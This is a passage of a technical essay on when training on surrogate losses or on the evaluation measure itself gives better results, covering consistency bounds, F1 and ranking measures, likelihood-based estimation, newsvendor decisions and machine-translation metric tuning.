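The theorem compares the trained model with the best predictor of any kind. If the chosen family contains nothing close to that predictor, minimising the surrogate can pick one of the worst models in the family. Ben-David and colleagues prove this with an example that has a single input, x, and four kinds of data point. With a particular choice of numbers, it looks like this:

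| x | Label | Share of examples |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | +1 | 10% |
| −0.1 | −1 | 40% |
| 0.1 | +1 | 40% |
| 1 | −1 | 10% |

The model is s = w·x. Any positive w gets the two inner groups right and the two outer ones wrong, for an error rate of 20%. Any negative w does the reverse and errs on 80%. The average squared loss is

0.2 · (1 + w)² + 0.8 · (1 − 0.1w)²

which is lowest at w = −0.58. Minimising the surrogate therefore produces the line that is wrong four times out of five. Adding a constant to the model changes nothing, because the data are symmetric and the best constant is zero.

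The other calibrated convex losses fail in the same way. At w = 0, the slope of the average loss is the surrogate's slope at zero times the average of y·x. The first is negative and the second is 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 1 = −0.12, so the product is positive and the loss falls as w becomes negative. The outer points are fewer but ten times as far from zero, and a convex loss penalizes large mistakes heavily. Ben-David and colleagues make the outer points rarer and move the inner ones closer to zero, which brings the chosen line's error as close to 100% as they like while the best line's error approaches zero.

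The failure occurs even with unlimited data and perfect minimisation, so neither overfitting nor poor optimisation explains it. A richer family that includes cubics removes the failure, because x·(0.5 − x²) has the right sign at all four points and multiplying it by 21 brings the hinge loss to zero.

For linear models, minimizing the hinge loss does limit the error rate if most points can be separated by a wide margin. Ben-David and colleagues assume that the inputs are scaled so that none is longer than 1, and that some linear classifier puts all but a fraction ν of the examples on the correct side of its boundary, at a distance of at least M. They show that the linear classifier with the lowest hinge loss then errs on less than (1 + 1/M) · ν of the examples. For M = 0.1 and ν = 1%, this bound is 11%. No convex surrogate can improve on it by more than a factor of two. In the four-point example,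 the bound is 220%, so it doesn't limit the error rate.

A newer approach builds the family into the theorem. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, develops H-consistency bounds, which compare the trained model h with the best one in the chosen family H:

R(h) − R(H) + M(H) ≤ Γ( Rφ(h) − Rφ(H) + Mφ(H) )

R(H) is the lowest error rate in the family, and Rφ(H) is the lowest surrogate risk. Γ is a function that starts at zero and never decreases, and it acts as the inverse of ψ. The two M terms are minimizability gaps. Each is the lowest risk that a single member of the family can reach over all inputs, minus the risk the family could reach by using a different member for each input.

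This helps, for example, when a model family limits the size of its scores. Suppose that all emails look the same, all are spam, and scores must lie between −1 and 1. The best model gives a score of 1, makes no errors and has a logistic loss of 0.31. The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues compares that loss with zero, which the loss can approach only if scores are unlimited, so it guarantees only that the error rate is at most 75%. The H-consistency bound compares the loss with 0.31 instead, and its gaps are zero because there is only one kind of input, so it correctly guarantees that the model makes no errors.

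In the four-point example, the new bound is no better than the old one. A line can fit any single point perfectly, so the gap for the squared loss equals its entire minimum, 0.93. With unrestricted weights, Γ is the square root, and the bound allows an error rate of 96% even for the line that minimises the surrogate. According to *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024), the gap is zero for the family of all functions and never exceeds the approximation error. The bounds are therefore most informative for families that come close to containing the ideal predictor, or that exclude it only because their scores are limited.

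Zhong also proves that Γ grows like a square root near zero for smooth surrogates, so a very small excess surrogate risk can allow a noticeable excess error. In the adversarial setting, where a prediction counts as wrong if a slight change to the input could make it wrong, Zhong proves that the natural convex surrogates have no useful bound for most families. Experiments by Long and Servedio, which Zhong cites, suggest that consistency within the family can matter more than consistency in general. In them, some losses with only the family-specific property did significantly better than a Bayes-consistent one.

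### Measures computed over a whole set

The error rate is at least an average over single emails. F1, a common measure when one class is rare, is not:

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

For a spam filter, F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of spam emails caught, FP the number of good emails blocked, and FN the number of spam emails missed. Suppose there are 100 spam emails. A filter that catches 80 and blocks 10 good emails has an F1 of 0.842, and blocking one more good email lowers it by 0.0044. A filter that catches 10 and blocks no good emails has an F1 of 0.182, and the same mistake lowers it by 0.0016. How much a mistake lowers F1 depends on all the other predictions, so F1 cannot be written as a sum of losses on individual emails. Bao and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Maximization of Linear-fractional Utility in Binary Classification*, identify this as the obstacle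 to ordinary training on such measures.

Developers can still use an ordinary surrogate by training on the logistic loss to estimate each email's probability of being spam, then choosing the probability above which the filter blocks an email. *Surrogate regret bounds for generalized classification performance metrics* (2015) analyses this method. The denominator of F1 is the number of emails the filter blocks plus the number of spam emails. Blocking one more email, with probability p of being spam, adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, which raises F1 if p is more than half the current F1. If the best achievable F1 is 0.8, the filter should block every email with a spam probability above 0.4. Bao and Sugiyama object that estimating probabilities well takes many examples, so they construct a surrogate for the whole fraction instead. In their simulations, it was most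 effective when samples were extremely small.

Building the measure into the loss does not guarantee that minimising the loss optimises the measure. Dembczyński, Jachnik and colleagues (2013), in *Optimizing the F-Measure in Multi-Label Classification*, examined the structured hinge loss, a well-known method for tasks in which each item can have several labels and receives its own F1 score. For an item with true label set y, the loss is

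max over y′ of [ 1 − F1(y, y′) + f(y′) ] − f(y)

where f(y′) is the model's score for a possible label set y′. The model predicts the set with the highest score.

Their proof needs only two labels, which could be "beach" and "sunset" for photographs. Suppose that among photographs that look alike to the model, 50% have neither label, 20% have only "sunset" and 30% have both. If F1 counts as 1 when the true and predicted sets are both empty, the expected F1 is 0.50 for predicting neither label, 0.43 for predicting both and 0.40 for predicting only "sunset", so the model should predict neither. The lowest possible average structured loss is 1. A model can reach it by scoring the two sets that include "sunset" at 0.1 and the other two at −0.1, but it then always predicts a set that includes "sunset" instead of the empty set.

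Here the wrong scores only tie with the right ones. If the shares shift slightly, to 49% with neither label and 31% with both, the wrong scores have a lower loss, at 0.996. Any scores that favour the empty set, which is still the right prediction, have a loss of at least 1. *On objective mismatch in molecular retrieval from tandem mass spectrometry* (2026) separates the shortfall on a measure into a part that shrinks as examples accumulate and a mismatch between the best decisions for the loss and for the measure. The structured hinge loss leaves such a mismatch, which more data cannot fix.

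Dembczyński and colleagues proposed a different method that estimates the necessary probabilities with a logistic loss and then finds the label set with the highest expected F1. They proved it consistent, and it beat the better of two structured methods on five of six datasets, by between 0.5 and 5.1 percentage points. The largest gap is the least reliable, because the structured methods were too slow on that dataset for the usual tuning. On a set of scene photographs, changing only the final decision step raised the F1 of separate logistic models for each label from 55.7% to 74.4%. The new step chose the label set that maximised expected F1, treating the labels as independent. *Convex Calibrated Surrogates for the Multi-Label F-Measure* (2020) builds a convex calibrated surrogate for this measure, using s² + 1 yes-or-no problems for s labels.

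Two ranking measures can have the same optimum and still give very different scores to a model that falls short of it. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen relevant item ranks above a randomly chosen irrelevant one, while NDCG gives extra weight to the top of the list. Pu and colleagues prove that a model maximises both by ordering items by their true probability of being relevant. But if the only relevant item ranks second in a list with 1,000 irrelevant ones, AUC is 0.999 and NDCG is 0.63. They call such cases extreme, but they also derive general worst-case factors for converting a shortfall on one measure into a shortfall on the other. The factor grows at least in proportion to the length of the list when converting from AUC to NDCG, but only with the logarithm of the length, or the square of that logarithm, when converting from NDCG to AUC. Perfect classification accuracy does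 not guarantee a good ranking, since a model can put every item on the correct side of the threshold and still order the items on each side badly.

On MovieLens-1M, a dataset of film ratings, Pu and colleagues compared a loss on pairs of items with a loss on whole lists. The list loss gave a higher NDCG on the top ten films (0.243 against 0.235), but this advantage did not show in AUC, which was almost the same for both (0.9207 for lists and 0.9212 for pairs).

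### Reaching the measure and tracking it

Consistency describes the result of fully minimising the surrogate loss. Developers also use the loss during training to decide when to stop and which version of a model to keep. *Value-Monotonicity Matters* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) shows that a loss can be suitable for training but useless for these decisions.

Chen and colleagues study survival models, which rank patients by their risk of death or relapse. The usual measure is the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that the model puts in the right order. The usual training objective is a likelihood, which also depends on the size of the scores. Suppose the first of two patients to die has a risk score 1 higher than the other's. The Cox loss, a standard choice, is ln(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.31. Doubling both scores lowers it to 0.13 and leaves the order unchanged. Chen and colleagues prove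 that all likelihood losses of the usual kind can fall this way while the C-index stays fixed. Once the ranking has settled, most of the remaining gradient changes the scores without changing their order.

Their alternative is a smoothed count of the pairs in the wrong order, so its value is close to one minus the C-index. They compared it with existing losses on 18 datasets of clinical records, scans and tissue images, changing only the loss. Over the second half of training, the rank correlation between falling validation loss and rising C-index was between 0.96 and 0.99 for the new loss and between −0.11 and 0.53 for the likelihood losses. With the new loss, keeping the version with the lowest validation loss instead of the one with the highest validation C-index lowered the test C-index by at most 0.011. With two existing losses, it lowered the test C-index by 0.08 and 0.11 on the worst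 dataset. *Don't stop me now* (2026) gives a similar warning about choosing versions of a classifier by log loss when the measure is accuracy.

A loss built to imitate the C-index would be expected to correlate highly with it, but this one did not produce clearly better models. On a set of head and neck cancer patients, the new loss reached a C-index of 0.626, against 0.629 for the best likelihood loss. On the tissue images, it averaged 0.671, against 0.679 for the Cox loss. These comparisons used the version of each model with the best validation C-index, so the likelihood losses' poor tracking of the C-index did not hurt their results. Developers who can compute the C-index regularly lose little by training on a likelihood.

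How closely a loss tracks a measure varies widely between tasks. Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Relational Surrogate Loss Learning*, measured the rank correlation between common losses and the measures they stand in for:

| Task | Training loss | Measure | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Log loss | Accuracy | 0.96 |
| Reading comprehension | Log loss | F1 | 0.79 |
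| Translation | Log loss | BLEU (overlap with reference translations) | 0.70 |
| Human pose estimation | Squared error | PCK (share of body joints placed within a set distance) | 0.47 |

Squared error on the joints' positions can correlate weakly with PCK because PCK counts only whether each joint falls within a tolerance. If the tolerance is ten pixels, moving a joint from 50 pixels off to 40 lowers its squared error by 900 and leaves PCK unchanged. Moving another from 11 pixels off to nine lowers the squared error by only 40 but adds a correct joint. Huang and colleagues then trained a small network to serve as a loss with a higher correlation, 0.86. The resulting pose model beat the previous best method by only 0.2%, so squared error had produced good models despite the weak correlation.

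A model's final loss can predict its benchmark score better than its loss earlier in training does. *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?* (2026) tested many configurations of models that both interpret and generate images. The final loss had a rank correlation of −0.93 with a combined benchmark score, close to the ideal of −1. A quarter of the way through training, the loss had a correlation of only −0.42 with the final score, so it was a poor guide to which runs to abandon.

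Even a comparison of finished models can mislead if developers vary something that affects the loss and the measure differently. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026) examined models that predict which item a user will choose next from a catalogue of about 13.6 million. Scoring the whole catalogue at every training step takes a lot of computation, so the model learns to pick the right item from a small sample. The study varied the number of extra wrong items in that sample and compared models by their loss on a fixed part of it. At two of the computing budgets, the loss ranked the options in almost the reverse order of their performance on the full catalogue. Using no extra wrong items gave the lowest loss and the worst performance.

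## If the measure can be trained on directly, is it the best thing to train on?

Some measures, such as absolute error (the distance between a prediction and the true value), can be trained on directly. Absolute error is convex and has a nonzero slope almost everywhere, so a computer can easily minimise it on the training examples. But on some data, training on a different objective gives a lower absolute error on new examples, even when the computer minimises both objectives perfectly.

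### The mean and the median

In a prediction problem with no inputs, the model can be a single number θ that serves as the prediction for every new value y. The evaluation objective is the expected absolute error, E|y − θ|, which is lowest when θ is the median m of the distribution. Empirical risk minimisation on this objective returns the sample median, because it has the lowest average absolute error on the training examples. Minimising the average squared error would return the sample mean.

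To compare them, start with the cost of a small error in θ. The slope of E|y − θ| is the probability that y falls below θ minus the probability that it falls above. That difference is zero at the median, and it grows by 2·f(m) for each unit that θ moves away, where f(m) is the probability density at the median. The excess risk is therefore about

f(m) · (θ − m)²

and its average over training sets is f(m) times the mean squared distance between the estimate and m.

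Suppose the values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Its mean and median coincide, and the density f(m) at that point is 0.399. The sample mean has a variance of 1/n, and the sample median has a variance of about 1/(4n · f(m)²), which is π/2n, or 1.57/n. Multiplying each variance by 0.399 gives an excess absolute error of 0.40/n for the mean and 0.63/n for the median. The median, which is trained on the evaluation measure, has 57% more excess error and needs 57% more examples to match the mean. The slope of the absolute error depends only on which side of θ each value lies, so the median ignores how far away the values are, which also carries information about the centre of a normal distribution.

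Now suppose that the values follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, which has many small values and a few large ones. The expected absolute error of predicting θ is θ − 1 + 2e^(−θ). It is lowest at the median, ln 2, where it equals 0.693. The sample mean approaches 1, where the expected absolute error is 2/e, or 0.736, so even with unlimited data its error is about 0.043 above the minimum. The density at the median is 0.5 and the sample median's variance is about 1/n with n examples, so its excess error over the minimum is about 0.5/n. With 100 examples, the excess is 0.046 for the mean and 0.005 for the median.

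| Distribution | Excess absolute error of the sample mean | Excess absolute error of the sample median |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.40/n | 0.63/n |
| Exponential | 0.043 + 0.37/n | 0.50/n |
| Laplace (symmetric, with a sharp peak) | 1.00/n | 0.50/n |

The median gets better with more data in every row, so training on the measure improves performance on it each time. But the measure is not always the best thing to train on, because the mean does better for the normal distribution.

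### Why likelihood can win

In *How should parameter estimation be tailored to the objective?*, the econometricians Hansen and Dumitrescu (2020) work out the general rule behind such cases. Their "innate estimator" is the one that optimises the evaluation criterion on the training data, such as the sample median for absolute error. They call another training criterion coherent with the evaluation criterion if both lead to the same parameters with unlimited data. Squared error is coherent with absolute error for normal data but not for exponential data.

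With enough data, training on an incoherent criterion always gives worse results than training on the evaluation criterion. If both estimators are judged on a new sample as large as the training sample, the incoherent one's total loss exceeds the innate estimator's by an amount that grows in proportion to the sample size, n. The innate estimator converges to the best parameters in the family for the evaluation criterion. With a fixed family, perfect minimisation and unlimited data, the evaluation criterion is therefore the best objective to train on, although others may tie with it. If the family is fixed and minimisation is perfect, another objective can do better only when data are finite.

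Hansen and Dumitrescu propose a likelihood-based estimator as an alternative to training directly on the evaluation criterion. It first uses maximum likelihood to pick the distribution in an assumed family that gives the training data the highest probability, which is the same as minimising the average logarithmic loss. It then calculates which prediction would score best on the evaluation criterion if that distribution were the true one.

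For absolute error, the two steps give the sample mean if the developer assumes a normal distribution. If the developer assumes an exponential distribution, they give the sample mean multiplied by ln 2, because the median of an exponential distribution is ln 2 times its mean. On exponential data, the excess is then 0.24/n, less than half the sample median's 0.50/n. So likelihood can beat the median on exponential data too, if the developer assumes the right family. The plain sample mean failed there because it comes from assuming a normal distribution.

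Hansen and Dumitrescu prove that this holds for a wide range of criteria. If the family contains the true distribution and some smoothness conditions hold, then as n grows, the likelihood-based estimator's expected excess loss is no higher than that of the innate estimator or any other coherent estimator that optimises a sum over the training examples.

The proof relies on the Cramér-Rao bound, a lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimates. Near the best parameters θ\*, the excess risk of an estimate θ̂ is roughly quadratic:

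excess risk ≈ ½ · (θ̂ − θ\*)ᵀ A (θ̂ − θ\*)

The evaluation criterion affects the excess risk only through the matrix A, which sets how much a parameter error in each direction counts. As the data grow, maximum likelihood reaches the Cramér-Rao bound in all directions at once, so it has the lowest average excess risk whatever the weights in A. Training on the criterion itself therefore gives no further advantage here.

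How much this matters depends on the criterion. Hansen and Dumitrescu simulated the LinEx loss, which treats errors in the two directions differently:

L(y − θ) = [ exp(c(y − θ)) − c(y − θ) − 1 ] / c²

With c = 2, a prediction that is 1 too low has a loss of 1.10, and one that is 1 too high has a loss of 0.28. For normal data with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best prediction is 1. The innate estimator is (1/c) · ln( average of exp(c·xᵢ) ), and the likelihood-based estimator is the sample mean plus c/2 times the sample variance.

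They drew 1,000 training examples at a time and added up the excess loss on 1,000 new ones. Averaged over 500,000 repetitions, the total was 4.34 for the innate estimator and 1.51 for the likelihood-based one. The innate estimator depends heavily on the few largest values, because a training value of 3 adds exp(6), or 403, to the sum inside the logarithm, while a value of 0 adds 1. As c approaches zero, the loss approaches half the squared error and both estimators become the sample mean, so the difference disappears. At c = 0.5, the totals were 0.569 and 0.563.

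A fitted likelihood is also easier to reuse. When the evaluation criterion changes, developers can keep the fitted distribution and repeat only the second step, whereas they have to retrain an innate estimator.

### When the assumed family is wrong

If the model is misspecified, the likelihood-based estimator can do worse than one trained directly on the measure, for two reasons. Maximum likelihood is no longer guaranteed to have the lowest variance, and the second step calculates the best prediction for the wrong distribution. Hansen and Dumitrescu consider the second problem more serious because it makes the criterion incoherent and more data cannot correct it.

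They tested this with data from a skewed, heavy-tailed distribution while still assuming a normal one. In the table, d measures how far the true distribution was from normal. The results are for c = 2 and 200 training examples, with the excess loss summed over 200 new examples. The last column gives the share of samples in which the Jarque-Bera test, a standard test for normality, detected that the data weren't normal.

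| d | Innate estimator | Likelihood-based estimator | Normality rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.14 | 1.52 | 4.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.58 | 1.48 | 6.5% |
| 1 | 1.90 | 2.04 | 18.7% |
| 2 | 0.96 | 5.79 | 81.1% |
| 3 | 0.44 | 12.45 | 99.8% |

The innate estimator begins to outperform the likelihood-based estimator near d = 1, where the test detects the departure from normality less than one time in five. A developer could therefore test for normality, find no problem and still choose the worse estimator. Hansen and Dumitrescu point out that a more sensitive test would not solve this, because it would also reject normality at values of d below 1, where the likelihood-based estimator is still better.

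Stronger assumptions can increase the likelihood-based estimator's advantage. If the developer knows the true variance and estimates only the mean, that estimator's excess loss for c = 2 falls from 1.5 to 0.5 in large samples, while the innate estimator's stays at 6.7. But a developer who assumes a value for the variance may get it wrong.

The same trade-off appeared in real data. Hansen and Dumitrescu forecast the average volatility of 646 stocks up to 22 trading days ahead, training on data from 2005 to 2012 and evaluating on data from 2013 to 2017. They compared training a separate model for each horizon on the evaluation loss with fitting a one-day model by maximum likelihood and applying it repeatedly to reach later days. Training on the evaluation loss did better when the model was misspecified, but maximum likelihood did better with a more flexible model, especially when the loss was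 asymmetric.

### From predictions to decisions

Operations researchers face the same choice when they use data to make decisions. In a standard example, a newsvendor has to order newspapers before knowing the day's demand. Suppose demand is normally distributed with a mean of 100 copies and a standard deviation of 10, each unsold copy costs 1, and each missed sale costs 5. The best order is about 110 copies, which covers demand on five days out of six and has an average cost of 15.0 a day. If both costs were 1, the daily cost would be the absolute error and the best order would be the median demand.

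Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, compare three ways of choosing the order from past demand:

- Sample average approximation picks the order that would have cost least on the past days. It assumes no family of distributions and is the same as empirical risk minimisation on the evaluation objective.
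- Estimate-then-optimise fits a distribution by maximum likelihood, then picks the best order for that distribution.
- Integrated estimation and optimisation also assumes a family, but chooses its parameters by cost. For each possible setting of the parameters, it works out the order that would be best if they were true, and it keeps the setting whose order would have cost least on the past days.

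If the family contains the true distribution, estimate-then-optimise has the lowest average excess cost in large samples, followed by integrated estimation and then sample average approximation, with ties possible. Estimate-then-optimise is also the least likely to exceed any given level of excess cost. The Cramér-Rao bound explains why it beats integrated estimation, because the excess cost is again roughly quadratic in the parameter errors. Integrated estimation can beat sample average approximation because it considers only orders that are best for some distribution in the family. This restriction makes no difference with one newspaper and an unknown mean, since every possible order is best for some mean. It helps when several products share a parameter, because data on one product can then be used to set the orders for the others.

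With 50 days of data and a known standard deviation, the newsvendor's excess cost is about 0.15 a day under estimate-then-optimise and 0.33 under sample average approximation. Sample average approximation does worse because it sets the order from the few days with demand near the cutoff for the top sixth, while estimate-then-optimise uses all 50 days to estimate the mean.

When the model is misspecified, the ranking of the three methods reverses. Suppose the newsvendor wrongly believes the standard deviation is 20. Estimate-then-optimise finds the right mean, 100, but orders about 119 copies, which costs 5 a day more than necessary however long the records are. Integrated estimation chooses a mean of about 90, because this error offsets the one in the standard deviation and gives the best order, 110. If several products share one parameter, a single adjustment cannot correct every order,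 so integrated estimation can also leave some excess cost. Sample average approximation does not assume a family of distributions, so its excess cost shrinks to zero as the records get longer.

Elmachtoub and colleagues simulated five products with 10 to 50 training examples. The three methods ranked as predicted at every sample size, both when the assumed standard deviations were correct and when they were wrong. As the assumed standard deviations moved further from the true ones, the order gradually reversed.

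### Slightly wrong models

In practice, nearly every model is misspecified to some degree, so the 2023 theorems, taken literally, would nearly always favour training on cost. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, call the earlier comparison "discontinuous" because even an infinitesimal error in the model family changes which method performs better.

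The new analysis covers finite samples and finds a "double benefit" of integrated estimation under misspecification. As the data grow, the excess cost of integrated estimation settles at a level no higher than that of estimate-then-optimise, and generally does so faster. The gap to its final level shrinks at a rate of 1/n, because that level is the lowest in the family and small parameter errors near a minimum barely change the cost. Estimate-then-optimise may settle away from a minimum, where a small parameter error changes the cost in proportion, so the rate is only 1/√n. If the family is nearly correct, however, both benefits are small, and the lower variance of maximum likelihood can make large excess costs rarer under estimate-then-optimise.

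Comparing the sample mean with the sample median, which minimizes absolute error on the training data, shows roughly when training on the measure becomes the better choice. Suppose values are nearly normal with a standard deviation of 1, but slightly skewed, so that the true mean and median differ by b. The excess absolute error is about 0.40 · (b² + 1/n) for the sample mean and 0.63/n for the sample median, so the mean is better as long as b² is less than about 0.57/n. If b is 0.02, the mean is better up to about 1,400 examples. If b is 0.2, it is better only up to about 14. A model that is accurate enough for a small data set can therefore be too inaccurate for a large one.

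Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*, turn this into a general theory by letting the error in the family shrink as the sample grows. If it shrinks faster than the sampling error, which shrinks as 1/√n, they call the misspecification mild, and estimate-then-optimise does best. If it shrinks more slowly, they call the misspecification severe, and sample average approximation does best. If the two errors shrink at the same rate, sample average approximation has the lowest bias, estimate-then-optimise has the lowest variance, and integrated estimation falls between them on both. Any of the three can then have the lowest total cost, and integrated estimation did in the newsvendor simulations that Lan and colleagues ran for this case.

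Some errors in the family do almost no harm, however large they are relative to the sampling error. Lan and colleagues give the example of a family of normal distributions with variance 1 and any mean, and a true density proportional to (1 + tz) · exp(−z²/2) wherever that is positive. The true distribution is not normal when t is above zero, but for small t it is almost the same as a normal distribution with mean t and variance 1, so changing the fitted mean absorbs nearly all of the error. Errors can harm the likelihood approach only if they affect the decision and the family's parameters can't absorb them. A general goodness-of-fit test does not distinguish these errors from harmless ones.

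### The case for training on the measure

Researchers have long advised training on the evaluation measure. Hansen and Dumitrescu trace this advice in forecasting to Clive Granger, who argued in 1969 that forecasters should estimate their models with the same criterion that will be used to judge them. Andrew Weiss took the same view in 1996, and some empirical studies have supported it.

Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of statistical learning theory, gave a related reason in the 1990s. His principle is that someone with limited data should solve the problem at hand without first solving a more general one, because the data may be enough for the specific problem but not for the general one. For example, a spam filter needs to know only whether each email is more likely than not to be spam. Estimating the exact probability for every email is harder, and estimating the whole distribution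 of emails is harder still. The support vector machine, a classifier Vapnik helped develop, follows this principle by using the hinge loss to look for a boundary without estimating probabilities.

A correct assumption about the family of distributions can make the general problem easy. Someone who knows that the data are normal with a standard deviation of 1 can learn the whole distribution by estimating its mean. The likelihood theorems therefore don't contradict Vapnik's principle, even though maximum likelihood estimates a whole distribution to find one number. Without such knowledge, learning the whole distribution takes far more data than finding its median, so his advice is strongest when little is known about the source of the data.

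The modern version of this position is decision-focused learning, which trains a prediction model on the quality of the decisions that follow from its predictions. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) illustrates the case for it with a choice between two routes. One has a fixed cost of 1, and the cost of the other varies with a single feature x, such as the weather. A straight line fitted by least squares predicts the varying cost fairly well overall but implies changing routes at x = 4, when the change should come near x = 1. Another line fits the data much worse but crosses the cost of 1 in the right place, so it leads to nearly perfect decisions. A straight line can't match the costs everywhere, and least squares makes it match them at high values of x, where the right choice is already obvious, rather than near the point where the choice changes.

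The line fails because the true relationship is curved, so the model is again misspecified. Liu accepts that decision-focused training can learn more slowly when the model family is correct. Turning a prediction into a decision discards information, since two very different predicted costs can lead to the same route. Discarding it helps a misspecified model by concentrating training on the errors that affect the decision, but a correct model could have used that information to make more accurate estimates. Decision losses can also be hard to minimise for the same reason as the error rate, so many researchers train on a surrogate instead.

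Misspecification also matters when choosing among losses that the truth would minimise. Hu and Kash (2025), in *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions*, study combining several such losses with different weights. The best model depends on the weights if the family does not contain the truth, but not if it does. For example, suppose we fit a Poisson distribution, whose mean and variance are always equal, to data with a mean of 4 and a variance of 9. Matching the mean gives an estimated variance of 4, while matching the average square, which is 25, gives 4.5. The second estimate of the variance is better, though neither is close to 9. In most of their simulations, Hu and Kash found that the estimate they wanted moved steadily in one direction as they raised a weight, and that the best setting often gave some losses no weight at all.

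### Which conditions do large neural networks meet?

The likelihood theorems assume that the model is correctly specified, and large neural networks come closer to meeting this condition than most models do. In classification, once the input is fixed, a single probability fully describes a label with two possible values, so there is no risk of choosing the wrong type of distribution, such as a normal distribution for exponential data. A language model's next token comes from a finite list, so a probability for each token fully describes it too. Only the rule that turns inputs into probabilities can be misspecified, and a large network can approximate a very wide range of rules. This favours training on the logarithmic loss even when the final measure is something else.

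When the final measure is the logarithmic loss, as it often is in pretraining, the innate estimator is the maximum likelihood estimator, so a developer can follow both Granger and the Cramér-Rao bound. The same is true for the Laplace distribution in the first table, because minimising absolute error is maximum likelihood estimation for Laplace data.

Neural networks violate other conditions of the theorems. The proofs require a single best setting of the parameters, but swapping two hidden units in a network, together with their weights, changes the parameters without changing any prediction. Elmachtoub and colleagues (2023) note that an overparameterised model breaks their assumptions in this way. The theorems also require training to bring the objective within a gap of its minimum that shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, and they keep the number of parameters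 fixed as n grows. The networks in Zhang and colleagues' random-label experiment, however, had far more parameters than training images.

Elmachtoub and colleagues warn that a correct model may need so many parameters that its estimates vary widely from sample to sample, and that a smaller, misspecified model may then do better. Other estimators can outperform plain maximum likelihood even when the model family is correct. Willard James and Charles Stein proved in 1961 that for three or more normal means with a known, equal variance, shrinking the maximum likelihood estimates towards zero can lower the expected total squared error whatever the true means are. The Cramér-Rao argument does not rule this out, because the shrunken estimates are biased. Weight decay, which penalises large weights in a network, works on a similar principle.

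The guarantees for training on the measure itself do not carry over to large networks either. Elmachtoub and colleagues point out that if a model may assign any decision to any input, sample average approximation overfits trivially, because it can give each training example its own best decision and make arbitrary decisions elsewhere. A network that can memorise its training set is close to this situation, since minimising the error rate does not favour any one of the networks that fit every training image. With the logarithmic loss, the resulting network depends on the starting weights, the step size and the stopping time as well as on the loss. Neither coherence nor the Cramér-Rao bound determines which loss will then give the lowest error rate on new images.

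## What have experiments found when models were trained on the measure itself?

Theory does not settle which training objective will give the best score with a particular model and data set. Researchers have tested this by training the same system several times, each time on a different measure, then scoring every version on all the measures. If training on the evaluation measure were the best choice, no version would score higher on a measure than the one trained on it. The trials below date from 2003 to 2022, and most used models far smaller than today's.

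### Scoring a translation

Many early trials come from machine translation, which has several competing automatic measures. All of them compare the system's output with a person's translation, such as "the cat is on the mat" from the system with "the cat sat on the mat" from the person.

- BLEU counts the runs of words in the system's sentence that also occur in the reference. Here, five of the six single words match, three of the five pairs and one of the four triples. BLEU:3 is the geometric mean of these shares, (5/6 × 3/5 × 1/4)^(1/3), or 0.5. The usual version, BLEU:4, includes runs of four words and covers a whole test set, since a single sentence often has no matching run that long. A penalty lowers the score of translations that are too short. NIST is a variant that gives more weight to informative matches.
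- Word error rate (WER) is the number of words to insert, delete or replace to reach the reference, divided by the reference's length. Here it is 1/6. Translation edit rate (TER) also allows moving a run of words as a single edit.
- METEOR matches single words, including synonyms and words with the same stem. It combines the share of the system's words that match with the share of the reference's words that match, and takes off a little if the matches are scattered. With its standard settings, the example scores 0.80.

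### Minimum error rate training

A phrase-based translation system, the standard kind in the 2000s, scores each candidate sentence with a weighted sum of about 15 features and outputs the candidate with the highest score. Gradient descent can't find the weights because the slope of the evaluation measures, like that of the error rate, is almost always zero.

With so few weights, this problem can be avoided. *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, 2003) introduced a method that moves all the weights along a straight line by an amount γ, so that each candidate's score changes linearly with γ. If one candidate scores 3 − γ and another scores 1 + γ, the first scores higher when γ is below 1 and the second when γ is above 1. The computer finds these crossing points for all the training sentences, calculates the measure once for each interval between them and moves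 the weights to the best interval. This finds the exact optimum along the line but not necessarily the best weights overall, so the computer repeats the search in many directions and from many starting points. Och reported that using the evaluation measure in training often gave significantly better results.

*The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization* (Cer, Manning and Jurafsky, 2010) used the method for a much larger comparison, training Chinese-to-English and Arabic-to-English systems on more than a dozen measures and scoring each system on nearly all of them. The table gives some of the Chinese-to-English results on test data. Higher scores are better for BLEU:4, NIST and METEOR, and lower scores are better for TER and WER. Bold marks the best score in each column.

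| Trained on | BLEU:4 | NIST | TER | WER | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU:3 | **32.52** | 12.22 | 76.53 | 66.81 | 42.94 |
| BLEU:4 | 31.80 | 12.14 | 76.75 | 66.78 | 43.29 |
| NIST | 31.67 | 12.38 | 75.20 | 65.78 | 43.11 |
| TER | 28.81 | **12.73** | **71.33** | 63.92 | 38.65 |
| WER | 29.88 | 12.64 | 71.85 | **63.82** | 39.76 |
| METEOR | 30.04 | 11.53 | 84.74 | 71.49 | **44.68** |
| METEOR, balanced | 31.98 | 12.44 | 74.94 | 66.09 | 42.75 |

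Cer and colleagues found that the best system by a given measure was usually not the one trained on it. The system trained on BLEU:3 beat the one trained on BLEU:4 at BLEU:4, and the system trained on TER had the best NIST score. In the Arabic trial, training on NIST gave a BLEU:4 score 0.27 points higher than training on BLEU:4 did. Training on the right kind of measure mattered much more than training on the exact one. The systems trained on TER or WER needed the fewest edits, but they scored between 1.9 and 3.7 points lower on BLEU:4 than the systems trained on BLEU:3 or BLEU:4.

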